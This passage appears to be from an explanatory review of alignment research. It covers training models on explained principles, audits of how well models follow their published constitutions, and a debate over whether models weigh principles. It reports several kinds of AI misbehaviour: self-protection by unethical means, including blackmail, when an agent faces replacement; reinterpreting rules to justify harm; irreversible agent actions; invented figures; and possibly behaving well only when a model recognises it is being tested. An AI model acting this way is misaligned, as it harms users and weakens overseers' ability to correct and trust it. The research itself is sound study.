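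The researchers applied the method to agents facing replacement, using documents that explained why a model should not protect itself by unethical means. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14% respectively. With much more fine-tuning data, this alternative matched the method's result on Qwen3-32B.

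Li and colleagues expanded a short set of rules with either explanations or further subrules, to the same length, and both versions reduced misbehaviour. Explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. Teaching reasons thus changes how a model generalizes from its training, though this could happen because the model learns to associate one preference with another, without weighing anything when it answers.

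### Compliance with published constitutions

The audit *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) measured how well commercial models follow their developers' published documents. It split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, into 197. An auditing agent then put models under pressure over several turns, and a separate search looked for failures in single replies. The auditors checked the flagged transcripts against the relevant document.

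| Document | Earlier model | Violation rate | Later model | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-4o | 11.7% | GPT-5.2 | 3.6% |

The remaining failures included irreversible actions by agents and invented numbers with false precision. Rates like these depend on the test. In *SpecEval* (2025), an earlier audit that used models as judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution. That score isn't comparable with either of Claude's violation rates above.

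The auditors say they can't tell from outside whether the improvement came from training on the documents, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested. The fall from 15.0% to 2.0% is therefore good evidence that the models behaved better under this audit, but it only weakly supports crediting any particular method.

A compliance rate is even weaker evidence about reasoning, because different ways of reaching an answer can produce the same rate. Suppose one model has learned to propose a trial task whenever an employer mentions applicants' ages, while another works out whether age is relevant to the job. Both would comply in the case of Ruth and Dan. But if the job had a legal minimum age, only the first would propose a trial task for an applicant too young to be hired.

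Kutasov and colleagues describe a case in which a good test score made the change look larger than it was. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations very unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

### Whether models have learned to weigh principles

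Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that training of this general kind produces habits of response when it should produce deliberation. He starts from conflicts between norms, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, which people can often settle by weighing the norms in context. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone breaks a promise to prevent a serious accident. The promise still matters, but preventing the accident matters more.

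Millière argues that preference training only strengthens particular responses to particular kinds of prompt. When a new prompt triggers two conflicting responses, its wording determines which one the model gives. He thinks this is why users can get harmful answers by making helpfulness more prominent in the prompt. He argues that models that reason in writing have the same problem, because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. In his view, real deliberation would require a model to detect the conflict between norms, assess how much each one matters in the case, resolve the conflict on principle and then act on the result.

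The attacks show that models fail to deliberate reliably. They are weaker evidence that models lack the capacity to deliberate, since people also fall for manipulation that exploits conflicting duties. Millière replies that people fail mainly under time pressure or mental strain, and that neither affects a model. But a model that can deliberate can still fail because of other weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to whatever is in its context.

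Millière's examples come from models that are now old, and the training results of 2026 partly support and partly contradict his views. Training on advice conversations changed how an agent behaves, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that training generalises only to similar prompts. But explanations worked much better than examples of good conduct, which fits his recommendation to train models to reason about their guidelines. He called an early method of this kind, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, promising but insufficient.

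*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) makes the strongest case on the other side. It re-examines MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers listed what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should contain. Models' free-form answers had covered only about 60% to 75% of these criteria. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the criteria themselves for 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and that rewriting these raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average.

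This is a good reply to the claim that models can't identify the relevant considerations, but it doesn't refute Millière, who objects to what models do with them. A model can evidently identify a consideration and still leave it out of its answer. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points in its lists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 53.5% in its free-form answers.

Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, similarly distinguishes recognising reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says that his group has mostly studied recognition. He thinks current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. But he also says that training models to obey rules has the side effect of making them press users to obey rules too, even absurd or unjust ones. In that case the training has carried over to new situations without the reasons a model would need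 to judge when a rule no longer deserves obedience.
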